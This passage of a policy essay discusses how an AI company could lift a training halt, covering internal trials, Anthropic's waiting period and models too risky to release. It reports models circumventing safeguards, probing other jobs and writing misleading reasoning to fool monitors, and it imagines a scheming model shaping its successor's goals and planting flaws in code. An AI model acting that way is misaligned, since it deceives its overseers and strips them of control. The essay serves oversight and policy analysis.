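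OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries drew on it, one of them by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, and the contest probably benefited. But if the model had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

OpenAI tested its rebuilt safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one, the model explored other running jobs without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access, and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

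The trial revealed faults that the laboratory tests had missed. Only a few people had access at the time, and OpenAI could withdraw the model without breaking any customer's product. If Larkfield went straight from tests to release, it would learn less and expose far more people to any faults.

The results after the repair are weaker evidence. A model doesn't always repeat its bad behaviour in a replay, so some of the apparent improvement may be luck. OpenAI also decided for itself which failures were minor. The day after it published this account, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The attack happened during a test, not ordinary staff work, so the claim about staff use may well be true. But Larkfield could run an excellent trial among its office staff and still have a serious accident in its testing department.

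A trial also relies on monitors that can tell what the model is doing. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading account of it to satisfy the monitors. The sources are anonymous and gave no rates, so it is hard to know how common this is. Anthropic has admitted to a related problem with Model 2. Its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, so the company was less confident in its risk assessment than in earlier ones, yet staff were using the model heavily.

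Larkfield should therefore start with a small trial on computers that hold nothing important. Alder should have no access to its own weights or to the code for training Birch. If the trial goes well, more staff can join and Alder can have more tools. But a month without problems among twenty users is little reason to give the model to two thousand.

### The same checks as release

Another view is that Alder should pass checks as strict as those for release before staff start using it widely. The closest published proposals come from 2025. METR wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) went further and recommended testing for "scheming" before any internal use. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Neither proposal was about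 lifting a halt.

Stix and colleagues also propose that companies give staff different levels of access based on need. One team would supervise internal use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. Before internal use began, the company would share a description of the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

Such strict checks are needed mainly because a model can have more power inside the company than outside it. Staff may use a version with fewer safeguards and connect it to systems that no customer could reach. Suppose Alder is a schemer and Larkfield asks it to write the programs that score Birch during training. Alder could reward Birch for sharing Alder's goals, and Birch might still pass every test that Alder had helped to write. Alder would not have this opportunity if it only served customers.

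Requiring identical checks for internal use and release is a problem because some of the evidence for release has to come from internal use. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model only because staff were using it. If Alder had to pass every release test before Larkfield's staff could use it, Larkfield would lose the chance to find such faults privately.

Some release checks, such as those on misuse filters, also matter much less when the only users are a few vetted employees. A sensible version would therefore be equally strict about internal use and release, but test different things. Larkfield would mostly need evidence about Alder's own behaviour and about employees who might abuse it before opening it to staff, and would also need to check the misuse filters before opening it to customers.

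Regulators would need to know when internal use had begun. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls for companies to report specific information about the models they use internally, either publicly or in confidential reports to regulators. Such reports would rely on the company's honesty, but they would at least require Larkfield to state in writing what it was using Alder for, and a false statement would be harder to defend later.

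### Research on successors last, and Anthropic's waiting period

Using Alder for research on stronger models could also come last, after Larkfield had opened every other use. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a step in lifting a halt, but it follows from the purpose of a training limit. If Larkfield may not train Birch, it makes little sense for Larkfield to use Alder during the halt to make Birch more powerful.

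This could let rivals that kept using their best models for research catch up, and Larkfield's researchers would have to do more of the work themselves. The company could partly offset this by letting its researchers keep using older models that it already understands well.

Anthropic has adopted a mild version of this idea. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it may not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers and let a qualified agency extend it. Freedom Bunker reported that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it should keep AI that improves AI from accelerating out of control.

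Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also gives people some time to study the model first.

Two weeks is short compared with the time between releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, an updated version on 1 September (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 84 and 69 days.

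| Waiting period | Share of the 84-day gap | Share of the 69-day gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 17% | 20% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 71% | 87% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 107% | 130% |

With a 90-day wait starting at each release, Anthropic would have launched the next Fable before its researchers could use the last one to improve future models. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, between the two Fable updates. With that model included, the last two gaps between releases were 21 and 48 days, both shorter than even a 60-day wait.

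But the wait starts when training ends, which can be long before release. For the Mythos-class models that Anthropic began holding back in February, a 90-day wait would have ended in May, before their general release in June. So the longer wait might not delay release.

How much the wait slows research depends on how much better each model is at research than the last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Larkfield needs 70 days of research to prepare a new model when its newest model helps throughout, and would work at half that speed with the previous one. A 14-day wait then adds 7 days, a 60-day wait adds 30, and a 90-day wait adds 45. If the newest model makes research only 10% faster than the previous one did, the same waits add about 1, 5 and 7 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little in ordinary times and much more when models are quickly getting better at research,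 which is when Amodei wants it to work.

Anthropic has also tried limiting a model's abilities instead of its use. During training, it held some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills to about the level of Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表* (2026). If this works, it has the advantage of limiting customers too. Under a waiting period, a rival could rent Fable for its own AI research while Anthropic's staff had to wait. But Larkfield would need good tests to know that a skill was really missing, and remarks about possibly being in a test appear more often in Fable 5.2's output than in that of earlier models.

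### Policing the safety exemption

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to the 14-day wait. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety, but as Tech Trenches reads it, the essay doesn't say that anyone checks the waiting period, records which jobs used the new model, or publishes the record. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

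The exemption would be difficult to apply even if everyone were honest. OpenAI noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained its long-running model to remember them better. The model then stayed within its instructions for longer. This was safety work, since the model had been ignoring what people told it. But a model that remembers its instructions for days is also better at long research projects. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a company could reasonably describe this work as either exempt or forbidden.

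Banning all use during the wait would be much easier to check, but it would also stop the safety work that the wait is meant to allow. A compromise would be to restrict Alder to a named safety team, on separate computers, and give an outside evaluator the record of every job. Inspectors could then check who had used the model without guessing why. The team's results would still need some control, because code that Alder wrote for a monitoring system might also speed up Birch's training.

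Embedded evaluators could inspect such records if the company gave them enough access. A separate worry is that an agency with the power to extend a 60-day wait could do so indefinitely for bad reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator and that Amodei says nothing about holding its officials accountable. But a longer wait alone would do limited damage, because the company could still sell the model and use it for everything except research on its successors.

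### Models that may never be released

Every sequence for lifting a halt assumes that Larkfield can eventually release Alder. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt their own companies can ever release their strongest models. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

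The report is good evidence that the debate is happening, but weaker evidence about the models. Its sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how many of them hold each view. Critics suspect that the companies exaggerate such dangers to keep competitors out. That explanation is less convincing here because the warnings came from employees, several of whom accused their executives of being out of touch with the risks.

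If Alder were one of these models, the release-first order would stall at its first step. The training-first order could continue, but each new model would probably be harder to release than the last, and the freeze might never end.

One suggestion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell narrower products based on them. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions products for businesses, science and mathematics. This approach works best when customers can check the results themselves. An Anthropic mathematician recently used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check the proof without using the model. A bank that bought a million lines of code from Alder would find it much harder to spot a flaw Alder had deliberately put there.

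The arrangement would also suit a company that didn't want to share its models. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that developers might cut back on outside access to gain a competitive advantage, and keep some of their best systems internal for as long as they used them. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is too dangerous to release or because it is too valuable. A regulator that accepted danger as the reason should ask for the evidence behind it.

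It should also ask what makes Alder unfit for release. If the only problem is that Larkfield's filters can't stop criminals from misusing it, a small group of trusted staff could reasonably keep working with the model. But if Larkfield can't reliably control Alder, its staff shouldn't use it for everyday work. The most worried researchers whom Freedom Bunker describes think even testing such models in-house is profoundly risky. Switching Alder off would end the danger from using it, but METR points out that thieves could still steal the weights. Larkfield could delete them, or keep one copy offline for safety research under much tighter controls. Larkfield would have no good case for training Birch until it understood why it had failed to control Alder.
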